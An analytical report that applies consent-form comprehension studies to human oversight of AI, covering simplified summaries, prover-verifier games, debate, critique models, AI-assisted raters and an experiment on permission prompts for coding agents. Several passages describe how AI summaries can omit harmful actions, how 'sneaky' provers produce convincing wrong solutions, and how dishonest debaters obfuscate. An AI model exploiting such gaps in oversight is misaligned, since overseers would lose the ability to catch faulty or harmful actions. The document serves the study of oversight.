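If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a gain of 4 points is an SMD of 0.4. An SMD of 1.73 is so large that, if scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the new form would outscore about 96% of the people who read the old one. A trial with seven people in each group would usually detect an effect of that size, and the smallest trial of an enhanced form had 44 people. If 1.73 were typical, nearly all the trials should have found a significant improvement.

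Both figures can be correct because they describe different sets of trials. The 41% covers all 22 interventions, while the 1.73 comes from eleven trials that reported results suitable for pooling. The trials that Nishimura and colleagues had to leave out include several without a significant effect. The pooled results also varied widely. The eight trials that used imaginary studies had an average SMD of 2.23, while the three that used real studies averaged 0.57, with a confidence interval that included zero.

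Even for the pooled studies, 1.73 looks too high. In one of them, a simplified form raised scores from 78% to 82% among about 100 people, with a p-value at or just under 0.05, which implies an SMD of about 0.4. For a four-point gain to produce an SMD of 1.73, the standard deviation would have to be only 2.3 points, meaning almost everyone scored nearly the same. Entering standard errors as standard deviations is a common mistake that inflates SMDs this way, though the paper doesn't show that it happened here. The paper also gives two different pooled effects for longer discussions, 0.53 in the abstract and 1.03 in the results.

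The scores from the individual trials are less likely to mislead. For the 21 enhanced forms with scores for both groups, the median gain was three percentage points. Fifteen forms lowered scores or raised them by six points or less, and five raised them by 13 points or more.

Two of these trials tested materials written at a seventh-grade level, with very different results. In 1998, Davis and colleagues revised a college-level form with help from patients, lowering its reading level to seventh grade, shortening it and adding graphics. Scores rose from 56% to 58%. In 2008, Campbell and colleagues tested a colour booklet, and scores rose from 64% to 85%. But according to the summary of Campbell's trial, *Impact of a Clinical Trials Information Handbook on Patient Knowledge*, the control group only answered the questionnaire, while the other group read the booklet first. The 21-point gain therefore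 measures the benefit of reading the booklet over reading nothing, which makes Davis's trial the better test of simplification.

Some fair comparisons did find large gains. A revised version of a standard industry form raised scores from 72% to 88% among emergency patients, and a sixth-grade form with illustrations raised them from 70% to 83% among women at risk of HIV. Simplifying the material that raters judge can therefore help, but an operator shouldn't assume that it has.

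### Shorter forms and clearer forms

The largest trial of a shorter form took place within START, an international study of when people with HIV should begin treatment. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 154 clinical sites to use either a standard or a concise form, and 4,229 participants completed a survey after signing. The standard template had 5,927 words and the concise one 1,821, which at 225 words a minute reduces the reading time from about 26 minutes to eight.

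Participants at sites with the concise form understood the study about as well as those at sites with the standard form. In the standard group, 82.0% correctly answered that treatment would be assigned at random, compared with 80.2% in the concise group. The median score was 13 out of 16 in both groups. Grady and colleagues had decided in advance to treat the concise form as no worse if it could plausibly lower the share of correct answers on randomisation by at most 7.5 percentage points. After adjustment for site, the plausible drop was under four points. Fewer people found the concise form too long (10.7%) than the standard form (19.2%).

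The concise form was much shorter but only slightly easier to read, at grade 9.2 instead of 10.3. Sponsors and review committees had resisted further changes. Participants also discussed the study with staff, who could explain what either form left unclear. At sites that always mailed the form before the visit, 86% of participants understood randomisation, compared with 78% elsewhere. Nobody randomised the mailing, so those sites may have been better at explaining the study. Still, giving people time to read is easy enough to be worth testing.

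Emanuel and colleagues changed the language much more. They asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a stroke-prevention trial and randomly gave each person one of three consent forms online. The long form came from a real trial. The other two used simpler words, shorter sentences, tables and timelines.

| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
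| Reading grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The medium and short forms had similar reading grades, but their average scores were ten points apart, so simpler language can't explain the difference. The short form probably left out detail or context that helped people answer, and 14.5% of its readers wanted more information about the study's procedures, compared with 2.9% of the long form's readers. Almost everyone felt well informed, so asking readers for their impressions would not have revealed the problem.

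The participants were not deciding about an illness of their own and had nobody to ask questions. They also answered from memory, which may favour a form with less to remember. START may have found no similar gain because staff gave explanations, or because the form's reading level changed only modestly. Both trials show that many words can be cut from long forms without harming comprehension, but not that further cuts will keep improving it.

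### Forms rewritten by language models

A language model can rewrite a consent form in seconds, and most studies of such rewrites measure readability. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, for example, estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula does not measure meaning. "Do not take the drink with these tablets" has a grade of 0.8. Removing "Do not" makes the instruction dangerous but lowers its grade to 0.5, so it counts as more readable.

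Text written by language models usually does well on readability measures. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written documents generally lowered the required reading grade by 10% to 47%, although leaflets on pain medicines became harder to read. The randomised trials in that review tested chatbots and decision aids rather than rewritten forms. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the reviewed studies of AI-written surgical forms showed that patients understood more.

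Simplifying text may also remove information. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, asked GPT-4o to rewrite liver-surgery consent forms from seven South Korean hospitals at a seventh-grade reading level while keeping all essential information. The share of difficult words fell from 77% to 49%. Liver surgeons who didn't know which version they were reading gave the risk descriptions an average score of 2.29 before the rewrite and 1.92 afterwards. This decline was not statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.06), but it was after the researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals and raters.

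The rewritten forms generally listed the same complications as the originals, but often omitted how severe a complication could be, what might follow from it and how doctors would manage it. A patient could read that liver failure was possible without learning what it would involve. Someone checking only that each complication was listed would have missed these omissions. One hospital's form improved, and it had started with the lowest overall score, so a rewrite may help most when the original is poor. No patients took part, so the effect on their understanding is unknown.

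Some studies report "comprehension" scores that don't measure understanding. In *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models* (2026), Luo, Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 and Grok-4 rewrite 33 Chinese consent forms for student counselling. The average "reading comprehension" score rose from 19 out of 30 to about 22, but this score came from ten students' ratings of how clear, friendly and trustworthy the forms seemed, not from a test of what they had understood. Grok-4's versions were also 40% longer than the originals.

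Experts scored the new counselling forms higher for specific detail, but they scored whether details were present, not whether they were true. The prompt had asked the models to supplement missing information, and the models had no access to outside documents, so any new detail about a particular university's fees or crisis procedures would have been a guess. Similarly, *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that over 80% of participants in a survey said GPT-4's summaries of cancer-trial forms had improved their understanding, and that errors occurred where the model went beyond the source.

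Patients and experts can also judge the same text differently. In *AI‐driven simplification of surgical reports in gynecologic oncology*, patients found GPT-4's versions easier to understand, while experts found them less accurate and complete on clinical and technical details. A reader who sees only the simple version cannot tell what is missing. *Using AI to simplify informed consent forms*, a pilot study at the University of California, Los Angeles, may provide more direct evidence because its comparison of original and AI-simplified forms includes comprehension quizzes.

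### Choosing what to leave out

One way to check which details a shorter text can leave out is to give readers access to the omitted material. In *Developing a Simplified Consent Form for Biobanking*, Beskow, Friedman and colleagues (2010) wrote a two-page form and put the additional content from a longer one behind 16 "More information" buttons. They asked 56 patients with diabetes to highlight any sentence in this extra material that would matter to their decision about taking part. About 61% highlighted nothing.

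This suggests that two pages covered what most people wanted to know, although the patients opened only about five of the 16 buttons on average and couldn't highlight sentences behind the buttons they left unopened. The researchers later moved many of the most frequently chosen items, including privacy risks and access to medical records, into the main form.

Readers can judge reasonably well what matters to their own decision, but they are much less able to say which details they need to find an error. For example, a rater who doesn't know that cold-and-flu drinks often contain paracetamol has no reason to click a button marked "Ingredients". Whoever simplifies a medical answer should therefore decide what to omit based on the mistakes experts have found in such answers, even if raters consider the relevant details dull.

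### Summaries by the system under review

Rewriting a consent form doesn't change the study it describes, but a rater who sees a simplified answer is judging a different text from the one users will receive. A summary may make an abrupt answer seem friendly, or remove repetition that would annoy a user. Raters should therefore judge tone and style from the full answer. When they judge factual accuracy, a summary can direct them to the claims that need checking, provided they can also read the original.

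People who oversee AI agents often depend on summaries because they can't read everything an agent produces. For example, a coding agent's command might delete a folder of customer records along with some old build files. The summary "Deletes old build files to free disk space" is clear and true but incomplete. An overseer could understand it perfectly and still approve the command without knowing it would delete the records.

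The agent may have left out the records because it never detected them. A system's summary of its own work is likely to be least reliable where the work is wrong, since the same mistake can affect both. Training on people's approval can make this worse, because people are more likely to approve work when its summary omits discouraging details.

Instructions can also bias a summary. In *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting*, researchers told GPT-4o to answer common questions about clinical trials within 50 words and to encourage participation through positive evidence. Under that limit, each reassuring sentence leaves less room to describe risks.

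A simple calculation shows how much omission can matter. Let m be the share of faulty outputs whose fault the summary leaves out, and f the rate at which overseers approve the other faulty outputs. If overseers approve every output whose fault is missing from the summary, then

false approvals = m + (1 − m) × f

Suppose overseers who read the full material approve 20% of faulty outputs, and a clear summary lowers that to 10% when it includes the fault. If summaries omit 5% of faults and overseers approve all of those outputs, the overall rate is 14.5%. If summaries omit more than about 11%, overseers approve more faulty outputs than they would by reading the full material. At 22%, the rate is about 30%.

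An operator can reduce m by taking the most important facts from a source other than the system's own account. Ordinary software can list every file a command would delete. A separate model can write the summary, although it may miss the same things as the first model. A fixed template can require an entry for anything the overseer could not undo, so that a missing entry is at least noticeable.

### Answers in checkable steps

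Another approach keeps the whole answer but divides it into steps that a person can check one at a time. For the paracetamol question, the steps might be:

1. An adult can usually take up to 4,000 mg of paracetamol in a day.
2. Two 500 mg tablets, four times a day, come to 4,000 mg.
3. A hot cold-and-flu drink can ease the symptoms.
4. The user can therefore take the tablets and the drink.

The first three steps can all be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them unless the drink contains no paracetamol. A sachet with 1,000 mg would bring the total to 5,000 mg. Raters who mark each step separately may miss this, so they should also have to say whether the steps are enough to support the conclusion.

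Splitting an answer into steps also gives raters more chances to reject good work. If a rater wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and the errors are independent, about a third of sound 20-step answers will have at least one step marked wrong. Checking rejected steps a second time would recover many of these answers but use up some of the time saved.

Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an influential early experiment with school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, had two roles. The "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.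 The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process, so the verifier's training data included increasingly convincing mistakes.

As training went on, people working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder for people to check, but training for checkability made answers somewhat less accurate. A developer might avoid this loss by training one model to find the answer and another to rewrite the solution in checkable form, though the rewritten steps might differ from the ones that produced the answer.

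The experiment is encouraging because people benefited even though a small model stood in for human checkers during training. But the researchers needed known answers to train the verifier, and school mathematics has them. When no available expert can settle a question, researchers may have no reliable way to teach the verifier which solutions are wrong.

In a debate between two models, a dishonest model can divide a false claim into so many plausible parts that an honest opponent cannot find the faulty one in a reasonable time. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a debate in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest model can win without much more computation than its opponent. The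 proof concerns idealised debaters and judges, so it doesn't establish that human raters would reach the right verdict.

In formal mathematics, software such as the proof checker Lean can verify every step of a proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. No equivalent tool exists for checking medical advice or most of what people ask an agent to do.

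### Comparing false approvals on the full and simplified versions

To test whether a simplified version is safe to use, an operator can collect outputs that experts have already judged, some sound and some faulty, and randomly assign raters to see the full version, the simplified version or both. Readability scores and raters' opinions can't establish this. No rater should judge the same output twice, since they might remember the fault. The system should produce the summaries as it would in ordinary work. If a pharmacist adds an error to an answer, the system must summarise the altered answer, because a summary of the original could not mention the new error.

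The operator should report false approvals separately from overall accuracy, as these invented results show:

| Version | Faulty outputs approved | Sound outputs rejected | Overall accuracy if 10% of outputs are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20% | 10% | 89.0% |
| Simplified | 30% | 5% | 92.5% |

Raters who see the simplified version are more accurate overall, and probably faster, but they approve 50% more faulty outputs. This increase is easy to miss because most outputs are sound. Whether the time saved is worth it depends on how much harm a false approval can do. The group that sees both versions shows whether access to the original prevents the extra false approvals or whether raters read only the simplified version.

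As in START, the operator should decide beforehand how large an increase in false approvals would be acceptable. Ruling out a small increase takes a lot of data. If raters approve 20% of faulty outputs with both versions, the operator needs about 1,000 independent judgements of faulty outputs per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of five percentage points. A smaller test that finds "no significant difference" could easily have missed an increase of that size.

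Experts should also mark which faults remain visible in each summary. If most of the extra false approvals involve faults that the summary left out, the summary needs different content. If raters approve faulty outputs even when the summary includes the fault, the wording may be unclear, or the raters may not recognise the fault.

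## Explaining again, retesting and assisting raters

Staff can find out what a person has misunderstood and explain it again. Consent researchers have had more consistent success with this than with simpler forms. An operator can do the same for raters where someone knows the right answer, but in ordinary rating work often nobody knows it. An AI assistant can explain an output to the rater, but its explanation may contain the same mistake.

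### Rereading and trying again

The national survey whose failure rates troubled the biobank panel, *Improving biobank consent comprehension* (Beskow, Lin and colleagues, 2017), was also an experiment. It divided people into four groups by education and, within each group, randomly assigned them a simplified or a traditional consent form. Everyone then took the quiz. For each item they got wrong, they reread the relevant section of the form and answered a second item on the same point.

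People who read the simplified form understood at least about as much as those who read the traditional one. The simplified form made no significant difference for the least educated group, which the researchers had expected it to help. Scores rose after the retest with both forms and at every level of education, although the least educated group still struggled. People with higher scores were also more willing to join the biobank. That may reassure researchers who fear that well-informed volunteers will decline to join, but the survey can't show that understanding made anyone more willing.

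Some of the improvement after the retest was bound to happen. The researchers randomised the forms but not the retest, so everyone who missed an item got another try, and nobody could lose a point. Suppose someone knows 15 of the 21 answers and guesses the other six. On average, they score 18 at first, then guess again on the three they missed and finish with 19.5 without having learned anything. To isolate the effect of rereading, researchers would need a comparison group that answered the second items without seeing the passages again.

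Someone could also pass the quiz from Vanderbilt University Medical Center by marking every statement "true". Each second item reverses the first item's correct answer, so they would get 12 of the 21 items right at first and the other nine on the retest, for a perfect score. Marking everything "false" works just as well. This is a real weakness because some people tend to agree with statements whatever their content. If the quiz varied at random whether the second answer matched the first, someone who always chose "true" would have about a 1 in 500 chance of getting all nine.

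Even a well-designed retest, if taken a minute after rereading, mostly measures whether people can remember a fact for a minute. That may be enough for a biobank donor, who has one decision to make. But raters have to apply what they learn to outputs they haven't seen, so an operator should retest them on new cases.

Suppose a rater approves the paracetamol answer that recommends a cold-and-flu drink, and a pharmacist then explains that many such drinks contain paracetamol. Showing the rater the same answer again would test only memory, so two new answers would be more informative. One recommends adding co-codamol, which contains codeine and paracetamol, to a full dose of paracetamol. The other recommends adding ibuprofen, which most adults can safely take with paracetamol. A rater who has learned to check the ingredients will reject the first and accept the second. One who has learned only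 that cold remedies are dangerous will accept both, and one who now distrusts any second medicine will reject both.

An operator can also measure how much the explanation contributed by randomly splitting the raters who miss an item. Half would get the explanation before the new cases, and the other half would go straight to the new cases. If both halves improve equally, the explanation added nothing beyond the effect of practice.

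### Teaching until people get it right

In trials of consent to surgery and other medical procedures, methods that actively involve the patient have tended to work better than others. Between 2008 and 2018, researchers published 52 trials of 60 ways to improve patients' understanding.

| Method | Significantly improved comprehension |
|---|---|
| Written material | 6 of 14 |
| Video, pictures, models or audio | 15 of 27 |
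| Several methods combined | 2 of 3 |
| Interactive software | 11 of 13 |
| Discussion with a test and feedback, or teach-back | 3 of 3 |

The perfect record in the last row comes from only three trials. A method that succeeds half the time would succeed in all three about one time in eight. Counting significant results also ignores how much patients gained and how many took part, and 23 of the 52 trials (44%) had a high risk of bias. Some passive materials also did well. When American eye doctors added an information sheet at a second-grade reading level to the usual conversation, cataract patients averaged 10.8 out of 12, compared with 7.7 for patients who had only the conversation. Still, the advantage of interactive methods is plausible, and longer discussions also helped in the research trials that Nishimura and colleagues pooled.

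Some studies now reteach people who fail a comprehension check. In *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans*, staff read and paraphrase a form written at a fifth-grade level, then use teach-back, and anyone who still can't pass after three attempts may not join. *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment*, a protocol for another trial of advance care planning, uses a similar process. *Protocol for combined N-of-1 trials to assess cerebellar neurostimulation for movement disorders* calls the approach "teach-to-goal", and the researchers plan to seek consent from a surrogate when someone can't demonstrate comprehension after several attempts.

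How well explaining again works must depend on the explanation. One expert whom Beskow and Weinfurt interviewed asked whether the second attempt would restate the consent document or put the idea in words that almost anyone could follow. People in the national survey only reread the same passage, so the third who still fell short might have done better with a skilled explainer. The explanation needn't be elaborate. *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity*, a review that includes trials with schizophrenia patients, questions whether a full multimedia presentation is worth the resources when simple corrective feedback can improve comprehension.

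Repeated attempts also make a test easier to pass by luck. A rater who misses one dangerous medical error in ten has an 18% chance of passing the 30-error test, which allows one miss. With three attempts, each on a fresh version of the test, the chance rises to about 46%, even if the training between attempts doesn't help. An operator who wants to offer three attempts therefore needs a longer test. If a rater fails the last attempt, someone qualified can take over those judgements, much as a surrogate makes decisions for a patient.

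### When the explainer may be wrong

A consent nurse can correct a volunteer reliably because the study protocol states how the trial assigns treatments. The pharmacist who planted the errors in a rating test also knows what the rater should find. An AI assistant that helps a rater judge an ordinary output may not have the right answer, especially if it is a copy of the model that wrote the output or was trained on much the same data.

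Such an assistant might clearly explain that the cold-and-flu drink contains a decongestant that is safe to take with paracetamol, but not mention that the drink also contains paracetamol. The explanation would then make the rater more confident in a dangerous answer. Teach-back would not reveal the problem, because a rater who restated the explanation perfectly would also leave out the paracetamol in the drink.

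Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can get useful help from a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. In an earlier test, the chatbot had answered three of each person's four questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They gave their own answer first, then questioned the chatbot freely and answered again.

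Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which is still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the chatbot's original answers.

Each participant had one question that the chatbot had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or did both. Most of the other successes came from slips or luck. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

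Before the conversation, half the participants read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each answer. These participants moved less towards the chatbot's original answer than the others did, and were right more often when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The finding about wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

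Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of benefit, especially as models improve. If the chatbot is wrong on a quarter of the questions, a 16-point gain on those questions adds only four points overall. If it is wrong on one question in 25, the same gain adds less than one point.

More encouragingly, Samuel Bowman and others reported in 2022 that people working with a chatbot did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. This may be because harder questions prompted longer conversations. But the pattern also fits people simply answering the questions they knew and copying the chatbot on the rest. That strategy does better than the person or the chatbot alone only while people can answer some questions the chatbot gets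 wrong.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them check the answers online. They paid 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its supporting argument, then did about 20 minutes of research. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. For a translation into Lojban, one item was to find the exact meaning of the word that GPT-4 had taken to mean "cry".

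The group with the lists averaged 73% and the group without them 74%, so neither beat copying GPT-4. Experts did think that, for each question GPT-4 had got wrong, at least one suggestion on the list was likely to point a non-expert in the right direction, but often fewer than half of the suggestions were. In the first wave, people with the lists did slightly worse than the others. In the second wave, after the researchers changed the pay and instructions, there was no clear difference.

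Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Unlike people who reread an accurate consent form, these participants started from an answer that might be wrong. They may have looked mainly for support for it, which would be confirmation bias. In both studies, they had recorded their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This may reduce deference, but it did not lead them to outperform the AI.

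### Sharing the work with an AI rater

People may be more useful if they judge only the items the AI is likely to get wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's language model. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared these judgments with labels from high-quality human raters.

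They also built an AI rater that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict among the valid runs, and used the share of runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority of several people.

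On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the order reversed. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and the human majority on 71.3%. The AI's accuracy on the remaining 1,638 works out at about 92.4%, so giving the 280 to people produces

combined accuracy = (1,638 / 1,918) × 92.4% + (280 / 1,918) × 71.3% ≈ 89.3%

This beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it did well on these same sentences, which inflates the result slightly. But a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

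Next they tested nine kinds of assistance against no assistance, each with different raters. The AI had been unsure about the 280 sentences, so it was often wrong about them. The results depended on what the AI showed the raters.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
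| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts improved most when the AI was right but did worse when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. Adding the AI's confidence score didn't prevent this. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, probably because raters could read a quotation and disagree with the AI's interpretation. The AI still chose the quotations, so it could have left out an important one.

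Individual raters were right 73.3% of the time with the evidence, and Jain and colleagues report 69.3% without assistance. The 69.3% doesn't quite match the table, where the two unassisted figures average about 67%, so the gain may have been closer to six points than four.

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice. The unassisted ratings dated from the first round, while people from every earlier round could take part in this one, so many had probably practiced more. The comparison among groups who worked at the same time is a better reason to think the assistance helped.

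Most of the remaining errors were on sentences that no person judged, so even perfect raters could not have corrected them. At a combined accuracy of 91.3%, about 167 of the 1,918 verdicts were wrong, and about 125 of those were the AI's confident verdicts, which the system did not send to raters. An operator who divides work this way should also give experts a random sample of the confident verdicts.

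### When raters outgrow the help

Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience checking facts. Individual accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Showing raters the evidence no longer detectably improved their accuracy. On the sentences where the AI was unsure, raters who saw its full reasoning, verdicts and confidence did worse than raters who had no assistance.

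The researchers did not assign practice at random, so some of the rise could have come from weaker raters dropping out. Whatever caused the rise, assistance that had helped an earlier group of raters did not help this one. Better raters have less to gain from a mediocre assistant, and they make more correct judgements that it could overturn.

An operator should therefore keep a small, randomly chosen group working without the assistant. If that group catches up with the others, the operator can withdraw the assistant or change what it shows. The comparison also shows how much of any improvement comes from practice, which may cost less than a new assistant. Each new version needs the same check because it may make different mistakes.

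### Critiques and debate

Critiques and debates are meant to counter deference by giving the rater a case against the output. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the AI wrote two full reports for the debate, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Raters who saw both did not over-rely on the AI, but they did no better than unassisted raters even when the AI's own verdict was right. They may have ignored the reports.

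Recchia and colleagues' first study used arguments in a similar one-round debate, and those did help when the chatbot was wrong. Its participants could then question the chatbot, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters saw two finished reports. The 280 sentences were also the ones on which the AI was least sure, so perhaps neither side had decisive evidence. Recchia and colleagues point to a similar pattern in 2024 experiments by Zachary Kenton and others, who used weak language models as judges. Debate gave the judges no consistent advantage overall, but helped them when the model under review was wrong.

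Debate can help a judge by supplying relevant facts. Jain and colleagues interpret earlier experiments as showing that it helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Recchia and colleagues also describe a risk of having just one adviser. In work by Akbir Khan and others, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, which made the judges less accurate.

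The evidence on critiques is mixed too. Jain and colleagues describe CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out flaws in outputs. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Critics that find more real flaws also tend to invent more. If a critic invents many, raters will either reject sound work or learn to ignore its warnings.

A critic can also mislead raters by missing a flaw. If it lists two stylistic faults in the paracetamol answer but doesn't mention the cold-and-flu drink, a rater may assume the list is complete. The operator could tell raters which kinds of fault the critic often misses, but would first have to identify them.

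### Measuring the errors an assistant shares

To find out how an assistant affects false approvals, the operator needs a set of faulty outputs that experts have already identified, divided into those whose fault the assistant catches and those whose fault it misses. Randomly chosen raters then judge them with or without the assistant, as in these invented results:

| | Approved without the assistant | Approved with the assistant |
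|---|---|---|
| Faults the assistant catches | 20% | 10% |
| Faults the assistant misses | 40% | 60% |

Even without help, raters miss more of the faults that the assistant misses, since those may well be harder for people too. If the assistant misses 20% of faults, using it reduces false approvals from 24% to 20%. If it misses 40%, using it raises them from 28% to 30%. The assistant's effect on raters is the same for each kind of fault in both cases, so the operator can't decide whether to use it without knowing which faults it misses in current outputs.

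Planted errors alone may give too favourable an estimate, because an assistant built from the current model is most likely to share that model's mistakes. The set should therefore include real mistakes that experts found without the assistant's help. It should also include sound outputs, to show whether the assistant makes raters reject too many of them.

The operator should also compare the accuracy of assisted raters with that of the assistant alone. If raters do no better than the assistant, as happened in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies, their agreement is not an independent check. Using a different company's model as the assistant may reduce shared errors, but two models trained on the same websites can repeat the same mistake. Information from outside any model is safer. For the cold-and-flu drink, the assistant could fetch the manufacturer's ingredient list and leave the verdict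 to the rater.

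## Keeping attention when approvals are frequent

Clear explanations and good assistants help only people who look at what they are approving, and many people don't. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms of service took the user's first-born child as payment and allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Most students (93%) agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses. The terms would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but students spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

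Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, ran a similar experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over. This time the terms demanded a kidney, and 83.4% agreed. When the researchers asked about any concerns, four people mentioned the clause. Participants claimed to spend 12 or 13 minutes reading the terms of real social networks, but averaged 81 seconds on NameDrop's. Refusing was not a sign of careful reading either, since the 83 people who refused had spent about as long on the terms as those who accepted. (In the student experiment, people who refused had read for longer.)

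These participants were reviewing a site they had no plans to use, but real customers read even less. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. A 2009 version of the study counted anyone who stayed on the licence page for at least one second. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that making the licence more prominent had little effect on how many people read it.

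Skipping a licence can be sensible when licences rarely cause trouble. In the 2009 study, shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, so they responded a little to apparent risk. Someone who has approved fifty harmless commands from a coding agent has a similar reason to expect the next one to be harmless, but an overseer's job is to catch the rare harmful one. Medical consent offers little guidance here, because a trial participant may sign one form while an overseer answers hundreds of prompts in a day.

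### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

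The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model blocks any agent action it judges too risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89.0%).

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's success rate did not change over the session.

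Waning attention may not explain the difference, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the comparison is between different people. Testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely than careful ones to reach their fiftieth prompt, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the moment of the switch at random. Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early.

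In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove inattention, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. But people reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. A plan is easier to have an opinion about than a command, and people may reject one because they prefer a different approach. The contrast suggests that the same users engage with some requests, but it doesn't suggest that they would notice a dangerous plan.

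Developers' own accounts also suggest they often approve actions quickly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% did. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%), so warning overseers about the risks may not make them more careful. Some of these approvals were probably reasonable, but the survey didn't ask whether the actions were familiar or harmless.

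In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) found that code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after projects adopted agents. Something other than the agents probably caused these changes, because they also appeared among 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity.

### How much human review added

Anthropic's figures also show how often the testers and the automated check made the same mistake. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers in the table can be found by subtraction.

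| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

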